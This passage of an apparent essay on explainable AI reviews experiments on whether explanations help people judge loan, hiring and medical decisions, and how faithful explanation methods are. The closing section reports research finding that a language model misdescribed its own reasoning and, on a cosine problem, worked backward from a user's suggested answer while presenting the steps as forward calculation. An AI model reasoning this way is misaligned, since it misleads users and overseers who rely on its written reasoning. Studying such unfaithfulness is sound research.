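The jurors' reasons help explain this pattern. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where people need to know only that they have won. Jurors who favoured explanation said it could help people learn and improve their prospects, and help staff find and correct bias. Vredenburgh stresses similar uses, which are worth more to a rejected job applicant than to someone having a stroke. The votes also fit Lazar's remark that medicine is unusual because doctors and patients mostly want the same thing.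 Neither stakes nor scarcity can account for the pattern, because a kidney transplant matters at least as much as a job, and donated kidneys are scarce. On this evidence, people want explanations largely as a means, and most of all when they can use them.

The kidney votes also show that people can value an explanation and still choose accuracy over it. Thirteen jurors considered an explanation at least fairly important for the patient, but only three voted for a system that would give one, so at least ten voted to go without an explanation they considered important.

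Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose partial explanation. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so the votes don't show the smallest gain in accuracy for which people would give up an explanation. The evidence jurors heard may also have affected their votes. One juror justified a vote by noting that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, but those patients currently have a doctor who can answer if they ask.

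### When the decision-maker would rather not know

People who make decisions can have their own reasons to avoid an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of $10,000. According to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI estimated the risk of default at below 10% for one borrower in each pair and above 90% for the other. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Many could also choose whether to see why the AI had rated a borrower as risky.

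In Chan's loan experiment, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others were paid like the lender and earned a dollar if the loan was repaid. Those paid like the lender were more eager to see the predictions. But *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was clearest when Chan presented the explanation as a check on whether the AI used sensitive features such as race and gender.

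The explanation could cost participants money. Those who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which meant giving up the choice the AI rated most profitable. When Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the study's registered plan, specifies this detail as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. Participants therefore seem to have been avoiding information that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable, not just the effort of reading.

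Chan studied people with power over borrowers, so the experiment cannot show what borrowers want, but it does bear on who should receive explanations. Under the oversight view, explanations go to the officers and engineers who run a system, and some of them will prefer not to look when an explanation might embarrass them or cost them money. A bank would have to make them look, or give the explanation to someone with different interests, such as an auditor or the applicant. Professional loan officers might behave better than online participants playing for a dollar, because they have legal duties and reputations to protect, or worse, because much more of their income can depend on the loans.

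Chan also let participants punish others who had accepted the AI's biased recommendation for the sake of their bonus. They took away 13.3% of these people's earnings on average, and penalties were 51% higher for anyone who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. Under the registered plan, participants paid one cent for each dollar they took away and gained nothing material from it. People apparently condemn deliberate ignorance about the grounds for a decision. But the ignorance here hid discrimination, and nobody knows whether participants would have condemned it as strongly if the AI had treated every borrower fairly.

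A second experiment suggests that people are poor judges of how useful an explanation would be. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants could bid for an explanation that would reveal whether this was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had penalised the gap, participants would know to distrust its label. But bids fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, bids rose by 23.7%. So the amount people will pay for an explanation is an unreliable measure of its practical value, and is even less reliable for any value beyond that.

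### Explanations that reassure without informing

If people wanted explanations in order to understand, an empty explanation should leave them dissatisfied. But social psychologists have found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a prototype program that recommended food. They split 30 participants into groups that received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to inspire about as much trust as the real ones. With so few participants, they rightly say only that such explanations "may" have this effect.

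*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found people harder to fool. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some received explanations that sounded plausible but did not match what the AI had done. These participants followed the AI less often than people who got no explanation, and participants in general tended to trust their own intuition.

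*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones for classifiers of different quality. Neither type increased users' reported trust. Adding an explanation reduced trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time. The type of explanation mattered most for a classifier that was right 76% of the time. Judging by their behavior, users trusted it most often when its explanations were faithful and mistrusted it most often when they were random.

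A refused borrower is more vulnerable to an empty explanation than these participants were. They could compare the AI's answers with their own opinion of a song or an item they were labelling, but she can't check the bank's decision that way because she doesn't know how its other applicants repaid their loans.

True explanations can also mislead people. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. It distinguishes explanations of how an algorithm works from explanations of why a company uses it. Participants regarded an explanation of the purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. Pamuk's proposal that governments justify whole systems to the public would therefore protect people only if governments reported a system's results as well as its aims.

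### People in the applicant's position

Two larger studies examined how people view automated decisions that affect them. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) was published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. In this study, 8,860 British adults imagined applying for credit and chose whether to accept or challenge five decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Three of the five were wrong, and participants earned money for correct answers. One group saw only the data available to the algorithm. Other groups also learned which factors it used and how much each mattered, and one of these groups saw the exact rule.

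Participants liked learning about the algorithm's logic. The share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to between 74% and 78%, depending on the explanation, and more of them felt confident about challenging a bad decision. But their judgements got worse, with the group that saw the exact rule judging 75% of decisions correctly, compared with 82% for the group that saw only the data.

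In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant who earned £280,000 a year because it ignored her income. About half of the people who saw only the data challenged the refusal, compared with about 31% of those who knew the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who knew the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and forgot to ask whether the rule was sensible. In Vredenburgh's terms, a causal explanation distracted them from the lack of a normative one.

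The participants risked nothing by accepting a bad decision, and the researchers used their own predictions of who would miss a payment to class decisions as wrong. Every group received some information, so the results don't show how people would have managed with none. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction, since an applicant who feels well informed may be less able to defend her interests than she was before.

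Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people about decisions by public authorities in three scenarios. People tend to see automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Giving reasons made both seem fairer, and reasons that were specific enough to the individual helped automated decisions more, closing most of the gap. This supports the idea that people feel something is missing when a machine decides their case, and that a reason about their own situation can provide much of it. But participants rated only how fair the decisions seemed, so a public body could get the same improvement from a well-written letter that misdescribes its system.

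### Wanting an explanation and being owed one

People want many things that nobody owes them. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might want to know who got one, and the bank would be right not to tell her. So even if everyone wanted explanations for their own sake, someone who thinks interpretability is valuable in itself would still have to show why the bank must provide them.

A preference for accuracy also doesn't cancel a right to explanation. A patient may decline to hear the details of her diagnosis, but that doesn't allow her doctor to withhold them from the next patient. The jurors who chose the unexplained systems were setting a policy for everyone, including the minority who wanted reasons. Their votes are more relevant to when a right should give way than to whether it exists. If explaining a diagnosis meant missing strokes, even people who believe in a duty to explain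 could put saving lives first, as Cheon's prima facie duty would allow.

The evidence bears more directly on the claim that people experience opacity as disrespect. The jury results count against any version of that claim that covers all high-stakes decisions. In the stroke case, 25 of the 36 jurors said an explanation was not very or not at all important for the individual. Rubel, Castro and Pham can say that accuracy outweighs the patient's claim to understand in an emergency, but these jurors seem to have given that claim little weight to begin with. The results are consistent with Colaner's view that opacity *can* dehumanize people, and with any view that the relationship between the parties matters as much as the stakes.

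Someone could also argue that opacity is disrespectful whether or not anyone feels insulted. People who have never received reasons from officials may have stopped expecting them, but that would not make it respectful to withhold them. Surveys can neither refute nor support this view.

Researchers could test the claim about experience more directly by adapting the voice experiment. They would tell all applicants that their refusal was correct and final, so an explanation could change nothing. They would then give some applicants the true reasons, tell others that the bank had reasons but would not share them, and tell the rest that nobody knew why the model had scored them that way. Finally, they would ask every applicant whether the bank had treated them with respect. If only the applicants whose reasons were withheld felt disrespected, lenders could avoid this by being candid about what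 they know. If those told that nobody knew felt just as disrespected, candour would not be enough, and lenders would have a reason to choose readable models even when opaque ones make no more mistakes.

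## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

On the oversight view, a loan officer who can see why a model gave an applicant a low score should make better decisions than one who sees only the score. Researchers test this by asking people to make decisions with advice from an AI system, showing some of them an explanation as well, and counting the correct answers.

An explanation can improve decisions by persuading people to accept an AI's correct advice or by alerting them to its wrong advice. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

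### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Without highlighting, accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. With highlighting, it rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but participants who saw highlighting did not do significantly better than they had alone.

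The system classified 86% of reviews correctly in testing, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews for the experiment so that half the advice would be wrong. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%, so participants had good reason to resist it. The experiment therefore doesn't support Buijsman, who cites it as a case of people ignoring a system much more accurate than they were.

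The cases in which participants disagreed with the system are more informative. Without highlighting, they switched to its answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, they switched 39% and 31% of the time. The increase when the system was right was borderline significant, and the increase when it was wrong was not significant. Highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. The task was also one where any explanation would struggle to help, because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Someone who doesn't know how fake reviews differ from real ones can't judge whether the highlighted words are good evidence.

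### How advice and judgement combine

For a yes-or-no decision, a simple formula gives the accuracy of a person and an AI system working together:

joint accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is how often people follow its advice when it is right, and w is how often they follow it when it is wrong. The first term is the share of cases in which people accept right advice. The second is the share in which they reject wrong advice, which leaves them with the right answer because there are only two options. The inputs below are illustrative.

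| | Opaque model | Readable model, useful explanation | Readable model, useless explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's accuracy (a) | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Right advice followed (c) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong advice followed (w) | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Joint accuracy | 89.1% | 90.5% | 86.5% |

In the middle column, the explanation helps a loan officer catch half of the model's mistakes, which more than makes up for the three points of accuracy the bank gave up by choosing the readable model. The bank's decisions would still improve as long as officers followed wrong advice less than about 64% of the time. If the explanation changed nothing, choosing the readable model would have made the decisions worse.

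The gain is also easily lost, because a model that is 90% accurate gives right advice nine times as often as wrong advice. If the explanation made officers slightly more suspicious of all advice, so that they followed right advice 93% of the time, joint accuracy would fall to 88.7%, below the result for the opaque model.

The opaque model on its own would be right 93% of the time, more often than any of the combinations. If only accuracy mattered, the bank should let the model decide without the officer. This example therefore supports explanation only if there is another reason to have a person decide, such as a legal duty or the need for someone to be accountable for the decision.

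*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a well-known hiring experiment by Dell'Acqua, raises the same issue. He hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a software job. He built the applications from survey data that included measured mathematical ability, and told the recruiters to judge candidates only on that ability. This let him count their mistakes, which Robbins points out is normally impossible in hiring. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had a system that they knew was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, but they received no explanations.

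Without AI, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 85% system improved on this by about two points and the 75% system by about three. The difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), although the weaker system's advantage was borderline significant on a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence. Ethan Mollick says in Big Think that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with no AI, but in Dell'Acqua's estimates they did slightly better. The effect on effort was clearer. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on an application without AI, no longer with the 85% system, and ten seconds longer with the 75% system.

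Recruiters using the 85%-accurate system were right about 74% of the time and followed its advice about equally often. These averages imply that they followed roughly 78% of its correct recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones, which does not fit the suggestion in the paper's title that good AI lulls people into following it blindly. Accepting all the correct advice would have added about 18 points to their accuracy, while rejecting all the wrong advice would have added about seven. On these rough figures, recruiters most needed explanations that would convince them to accept correct advice.

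However, average accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average gain can hide rare but severe failures. If a hospital's model is right 99% of the time, an explanation that reduces w, the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept, from 90% to 50% raises joint accuracy by only 0.4 points. That gain could still be very valuable if the mistakes it prevents would have killed patients.

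### Explanations that changed little

Experiments with the common explanation methods have produced mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of scores that show how much each detail contributed to a particular AI decision. The scores helped people rely on the AI appropriately in two studies, made their reliance less appropriate in two and had no effect in one. In one of the studies where scores helped, counterfactual explanations had no effect. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) concludes that adding explanations does not appear to reduce over-reliance, and notes that some studies suggest explanations increase it.

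More informative explanations can also be more misleading. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with feature scores, and 70.9% when the explanation consisted of the outcomes that the AI predicted. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw feature scores, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

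People who overestimate their own performance may not think they need help. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), explanations made no significant difference to such participants, who relied on the AI less appropriately than those who judged themselves accurately.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting words. The likely reason is that only the accuracy figure shows how often the advice is right. This fits the view that a good record matters more than an explanation. But people also adjust too little to accuracy figures. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when they believed it was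 60% accurate.

### Explanations that make answers easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, they may as well trust the AI. Explanations should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

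They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones, where people could more easily find the way themselves. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size, presumably because following it was too much work.

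Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the mistakes obvious by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder. This is more sensible than the bidding in Chan's loan experiment, where people offered less for an explanation when it became more useful.

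These are the most encouraging results for explanation as a means, but they are not evidence for interpretability. The researchers simulated the maze AI by choosing its answers and drawing its paths, so it had no inner workings to understand. The paths were useful because they let people check the answers against the maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes more generally that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, and are useful only when they let people verify the answer.

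Few explanations of a loan refusal would pass that test. A loan officer can check whether the model used the right income, or whether someone averaged a year's earnings incorrectly, but she can't check a prediction that the applicant will default, however faithfully the bank describes the calculation behind it. A doctor is better off if the model marks part of a scan, because she can look there and decide whether there is a tumour.

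An explanation can also reduce over-reliance by making people think. Buçinca and colleagues use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that do this, such as making people wait before they see an AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures made people follow both wrong and right advice less often, and people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues applied cognitive forcing by leaving out part of each explanation. They asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

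People who value explanations for different reasons would draw different conclusions from this result. If an explanation is only a tool for catching mistakes, a bank should give its officers an incomplete one whenever that keeps them alert. Someone who thinks a refused applicant is owed an explanation would not accept giving the applicant an incomplete one for that reason. The bank may need to prepare different explanations for the officer and the applicant.

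### Advice from language models

*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared people who received only a chatbot's answers with people who received instructions for solving the problem, either alone or with the answers. As Buijsman describes the experiment, participants solved reasoning puzzles, and those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse. Buijsman takes this as evidence that explanations keep people vigilant. But instructions for solving a puzzle need not describe how the chatbot reached its answer, so the experiment, like the maze studies, mainly supports giving people a way to check answers.

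More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI a little more, whether or not it was right. That improves results when the AI is usually right, but an instruction to trust it more might do the same.

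*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the AI's explanations more often reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations was small (r = 0.26). People who already distrust an AI may be more likely to check the evidence. But if seeing the evidence makes people more careful, a bank would do better to show its officers the relevant payslips than a paragraph about them.

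### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

All these experiments study people who make decisions. Vredenburgh's argument also depends on whether explanations help the people affected challenge mistakes successfully, and there seems to be no controlled study of that. It is plausible that they do, since, as Buijsman points out, people can't dispute an inference they don't know about. Deanna Amato's successful case against Robodebt is consistent with this, but one case doesn't show how often challenges succeed because of explanations.

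The share of wrongful refusals corrected on appeal depends on how many wrongly refused people appeal and how often they win. If 10% appeal and half of them win, the bank corrects 5% of its wrongful refusals. An explanation could increase appeals by showing people that they have a case, or raise the success rate by helping them argue it. It could also reduce appeals by making a bad decision sound reasonable. Belton and colleagues found signs of this in their credit experiment, though participants only chose whether to challenge a decision and did not have to argue their case.

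Winning also depends on the person who hears the appeal. If she sees the model's original recommendation, she may defer to it for the same reasons as the first officer. Researchers could test both stages by randomly varying the letters a lender sends to refused applicants and having independent reviewers decide which refusals were wrong. They would need to compare how many wrongful refusals were overturned for each version of the letter, rather than how many people complained or felt satisfied.

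### What the weak results count against

Buijsman blames the methods, pointing out that people who see feature scores or counterfactuals are often no better at predicting what the model will do in a new case. By Lazar's definition, these displays would not be explanations, because they gave people no justified understanding. The experiments would then provide little evidence about how real understanding could affect decisions.

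This is a reasonable reading, but if every disappointing result is blamed on a bad explanation, no experiment could count against explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring understanding separately. They would check whether an explanation helps people predict the model's outputs, and then whether the people who can predict them make better decisions. If those people did no better, the failure could not be blamed on the explanation method.

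There are already reasons to doubt that better methods would be enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that even explanations written by humans appear to increase reliance on both right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues add that people can learn to recognise a model's mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate, the person or the model, and no explanation will change that. Even when there is a pattern, the person must know something the model doesn't, as when a doctor knows why patients with asthma survived pneumonia.

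The results are therefore strong evidence against assuming that an officer can supervise a model because her screen shows a list of reasons. A bank that relies on such a display for oversight should have to show that it works for its own staff and decisions, and that it works better than cheaper measures such as stating the model's accuracy or rewarding officers for catching mistakes. The results are much weaker evidence against explanations for engineers. Participants in these experiments usually had a minute or less to judge a single case, while an engineer can spend weeks looking for one fault that affects thousands of cases. Someone who finds that a model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk can fix the fault for all later predictions, and that benefit would not show up in an experiment that measures individual decisions.

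## Tests of how faithful explanations are

An engineer who trusts a false explanation may repair the wrong part of a model, and a rejected applicant who trusts one may spend two years paying off debts that had no effect on the decision. Researchers therefore try to measure how faithful explanations are by comparing them with the systems they describe. No measure suits everyone, because auditors, applicants and safety engineers can tolerate different kinds of error.

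### Agreement with the real model

Suppose the bank explains its complex model by training a small decision tree to imitate it. Call the real model f and the simple one g. The usual measure, surrogate fidelity, is the share of cases in which the two give the same result:

fidelity = number of cases in which g(x) = f(x) ÷ total number of cases

Accuracy plays no part in this. If the tree copied every mistake the real model made, its fidelity would be perfect.

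In an invented example, a model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and a decision tree built to explain the model matches its decision for 95% of them. The 500 mismatches may be spread unevenly between the applicants the model approved and those it refused.

| Real model's decision | Applicants | Mismatches | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved | 8,000 | 100 | 98.75% |
| Refused | 2,000 | 400 | 80% |
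| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The tree would have approved 400 of the people the bank refused, so no path through it can explain their refusals. One in five refused applicants would get an explanation that does not fit the decision, even though the bank could truthfully advertise 95% fidelity.

The bank knows who these 400 people are, because it has both models' results for everyone. It could send their files to a loan officer instead of sending the applicants the tree's reasons. The other 1,600 refusals are harder to check, because the two models agree about them but may have reached the same result in different ways. The number of bad explanations could therefore be well above 400.

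Uneven fidelity also occurs in real data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues applied four explanation methods to two kinds of complex model that predicted income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups defined by sex or race by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the overall average. Giving more weight to groups with lower fidelity when training the simple models used as explanations narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

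### How much fidelity each purpose needs

An auditor looking for bias across thousands of decisions can accept mistakes about individuals, provided they do not distort the comparison between groups. Suppose the real model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, while the tree approves 80% of men and 70% of women. An auditor who studied only the tree would see a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the gap always equals the difference between the tree's average errors for the two groups. Here the tree's average error is zero for men and 10 points in favor of women, so it understates the gap by 10 points.

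In this calculation, opposite errors cancel out. If the tree wrongly approved ten women and wrongly refused ten others, the auditor would still measure the gap correctly, but twenty women would have explanations that did not fit the decisions they received.

High average fidelity limits how wrong the auditor can be. With 95% agreement and two groups of equal size, the tree can misstate the gap by at most 10 points, so it can reliably detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 5. The limit is much looser for small groups, since 500 mismatches could include every member of a minority of 500. An auditor who only wants the size of the gap should calculate it from the bank's actual decisions. The tree is more useful for suggesting which details of the applications produce the gap.

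Citizens who want to judge whether an institution uses its power properly are in much the same position as this auditor. To meet Lazar's publicity requirement, the institution therefore needs explanations that are faithful across groups and ordinary records of who authorised the system and why.

An explanation method that is accurate on average does little for a refused applicant, who needs an explanation that fits her own case. Some methods try to provide one by imitating the model only for applications close to hers. The best known is LIME, which makes many small changes to the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Boge and Mosig (2025) point out in *Put it to the Test* that the weights LIME reports are those of the simple formula. How well they describe the real model depends on how closely the formula matches it near that application.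 Even a close match there doesn't show that the formula would explain anyone else's refusal.

Safety engineers have to worry about the worst case. If an engineer checks 10,000 random cases and finds no mismatch between the explanation and the model, she can be 95% confident only that mismatches occur in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. That could still mean about 300 mismatches in a million decisions. The dangerous ones may also arise in circumstances that random tests rarely include, so safety researchers who audit a model deliberately search for conditions that make it misbehave. An explanation with 99.9% average fidelity could be worthless to them if the remaining 0.1% contained the behaviour they feared.

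### When explanation methods disagree

A decision tree can give the same results as the model it is meant to explain while using different information. If people in one postcode tend to have large debts, a tree that looks at debts may refuse the same people as a model that looks at postcodes. To test whether the model relies on the postcode, the bank can change only that detail and see whether the score changes.

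Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of AI systems should face tests of this kind, as scientific explanations do. In their example from particle physics, physicists suspected that neural networks trained to separate signals from background noise had learned certain physical quantities without being given them. Supplying those quantities directly hardly improved performance, which suggested that the networks already had the information. Removing the information from the data ruined performance, which suggested that the networks relied on it. The experiments gave good evidence of what the networks had learned, but none of how they stored it. Evidence like this could satisfy an applicant who wants to know whether her postcode counted against her.

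Outsiders often cannot run such tests because they have no access to the model. They usually cannot compare an explanation with the correct one either, because if they had the correct one they would not need the explanation. In practice, many people run several methods and see whether the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a loan refusal where, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal and, according to another, it counted against refusing.

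Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular methods. One of their measures is the share of top reasons that two methods have in common, so two lists of five that share three reasons score 60%. On a neural network trained with COMPAS data, the methods agreed fairly well by this measure. But those data contain only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The methods disagreed much more on stricter measures, which also compare the order of the reasons. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions for several defendants.

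The methods disagreed more on a set of German loan applications with twenty features, and even more on news articles, where every word is a feature. On images, LIME and a similar method ranked regions of a picture in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods' rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Four of the six methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Two of these measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, and the other two estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. The sensitivity methods agreed closely with each other, the contribution methods also agreed with each other, and the disagreements were mostly between the two kinds. For example, the score of an applicant who has never missed a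 payment might be very sensitive to a missed payment, even though missed payments contributed nothing to her refusal. If the bank lists "missed payments" in her letter because the score is sensitive to them, she will reasonably think it has confused her with somebody else.

When explanations conflict, practitioners rarely choose between them by working out which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

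*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could help engineers who treat explanations as one signal among several. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a bank could not offer their agreement as proof that it had told an applicant the truth. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that people can make such methods produce misleading explanations, which is a reason not to let the institution under scrutiny choose the method.

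### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells him he would have got it if he earned £45,000. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change.

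The bank can easily check this kind of explanation by entering the application again with the higher income and everything else unchanged. If the model approves it, the explanation is true of the model, however complex the model is. A counterfactual therefore avoids the main weakness of the decision tree, which may not match the model at all.

But a true counterfactual can omit the reasons for the decision. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant scores 95. The invented figures below compare this applicant with people who only just passed.

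| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed payments | 5 | 35 | −30 |
| Income | 30 | 27 | +3 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| Total | 95 | 102 | −7 |

If another year in her job would earn her five more points, the lender can truthfully say that she would have got the loan had she been there a year longer. But her time in the job already counts in her favour compared with people who just passed. The lender refused her mainly because of her missed payments, which the counterfactual does not mention. If the missed payments were recorded by mistake, she would wait a year instead of correcting the record immediately.

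Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires. One official method of finding those reasons, the comparison in the table, would pick out the missed payments. Barocas and colleagues link principal reasons to the idea that people deserve to know what dominated a decision about them, and counterfactuals to the idea that people need to know how to get a better result. Both explanations are true, but the counterfactual may satisfy an applicant who wants to qualify next year and does not satisfy one who wants to know how the lender judged her.

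Counterfactuals can also be poor advice. The bank's calculation holds everything else fixed, but people usually cannot change one thing at a time. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who raises his income by changing jobs but is still turned down because he has lost his record of long employment. If he stays and waits for a raise, his income and length of employment both increase, and he may need less extra income than the bank told him.

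The bank even has some choice over which change counts as "smallest", because there is no natural scale for comparing £5,000 of income with six months in a job. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals so that people can pick a realistic one. Barocas and colleagues reply that offering enough of them will eventually reveal the bank's model, which the bank may refuse to do. If the bank offers only a few, it decides which options the applicant hears about, and it may choose those that suit its interests.

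A faithful counterfactual explanation gives no reason to think the model is sensible. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts people because they are Capricorns. A bank that lent on this basis could accurately tell every refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been a Capricorn.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models produce a different kind of explanation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a bank used such a model to assess loan applications, these steps might look like the reasons for each decision. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treat chains of thought as an interpretability technique. It recommends against relying on them for this without further checks, although they are still useful for communication.

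*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such checks, made by tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

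The researchers also gave the model a problem that involved a cosine it could not work out, and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, then wrote out the steps as if it had calculated forwards. On an easier problem, it did carry out the steps it wrote.

The false account of the addition does little harm, because the school method justifies the answer even though the model did not use it. The false account of the cosine is worse, because it makes the user's guess look like the result of an independent calculation. If a loan officer mentioned that she was inclined to refuse an applicant, she might receive a page of reasoning that only restated her own opinion.

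This kind of tracing also has a fidelity problem, because Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified replacement for the network. They then alter the original network to see whether it responds as they predict. They obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples prove that written reasoning can be unfaithful, but not how often it is.

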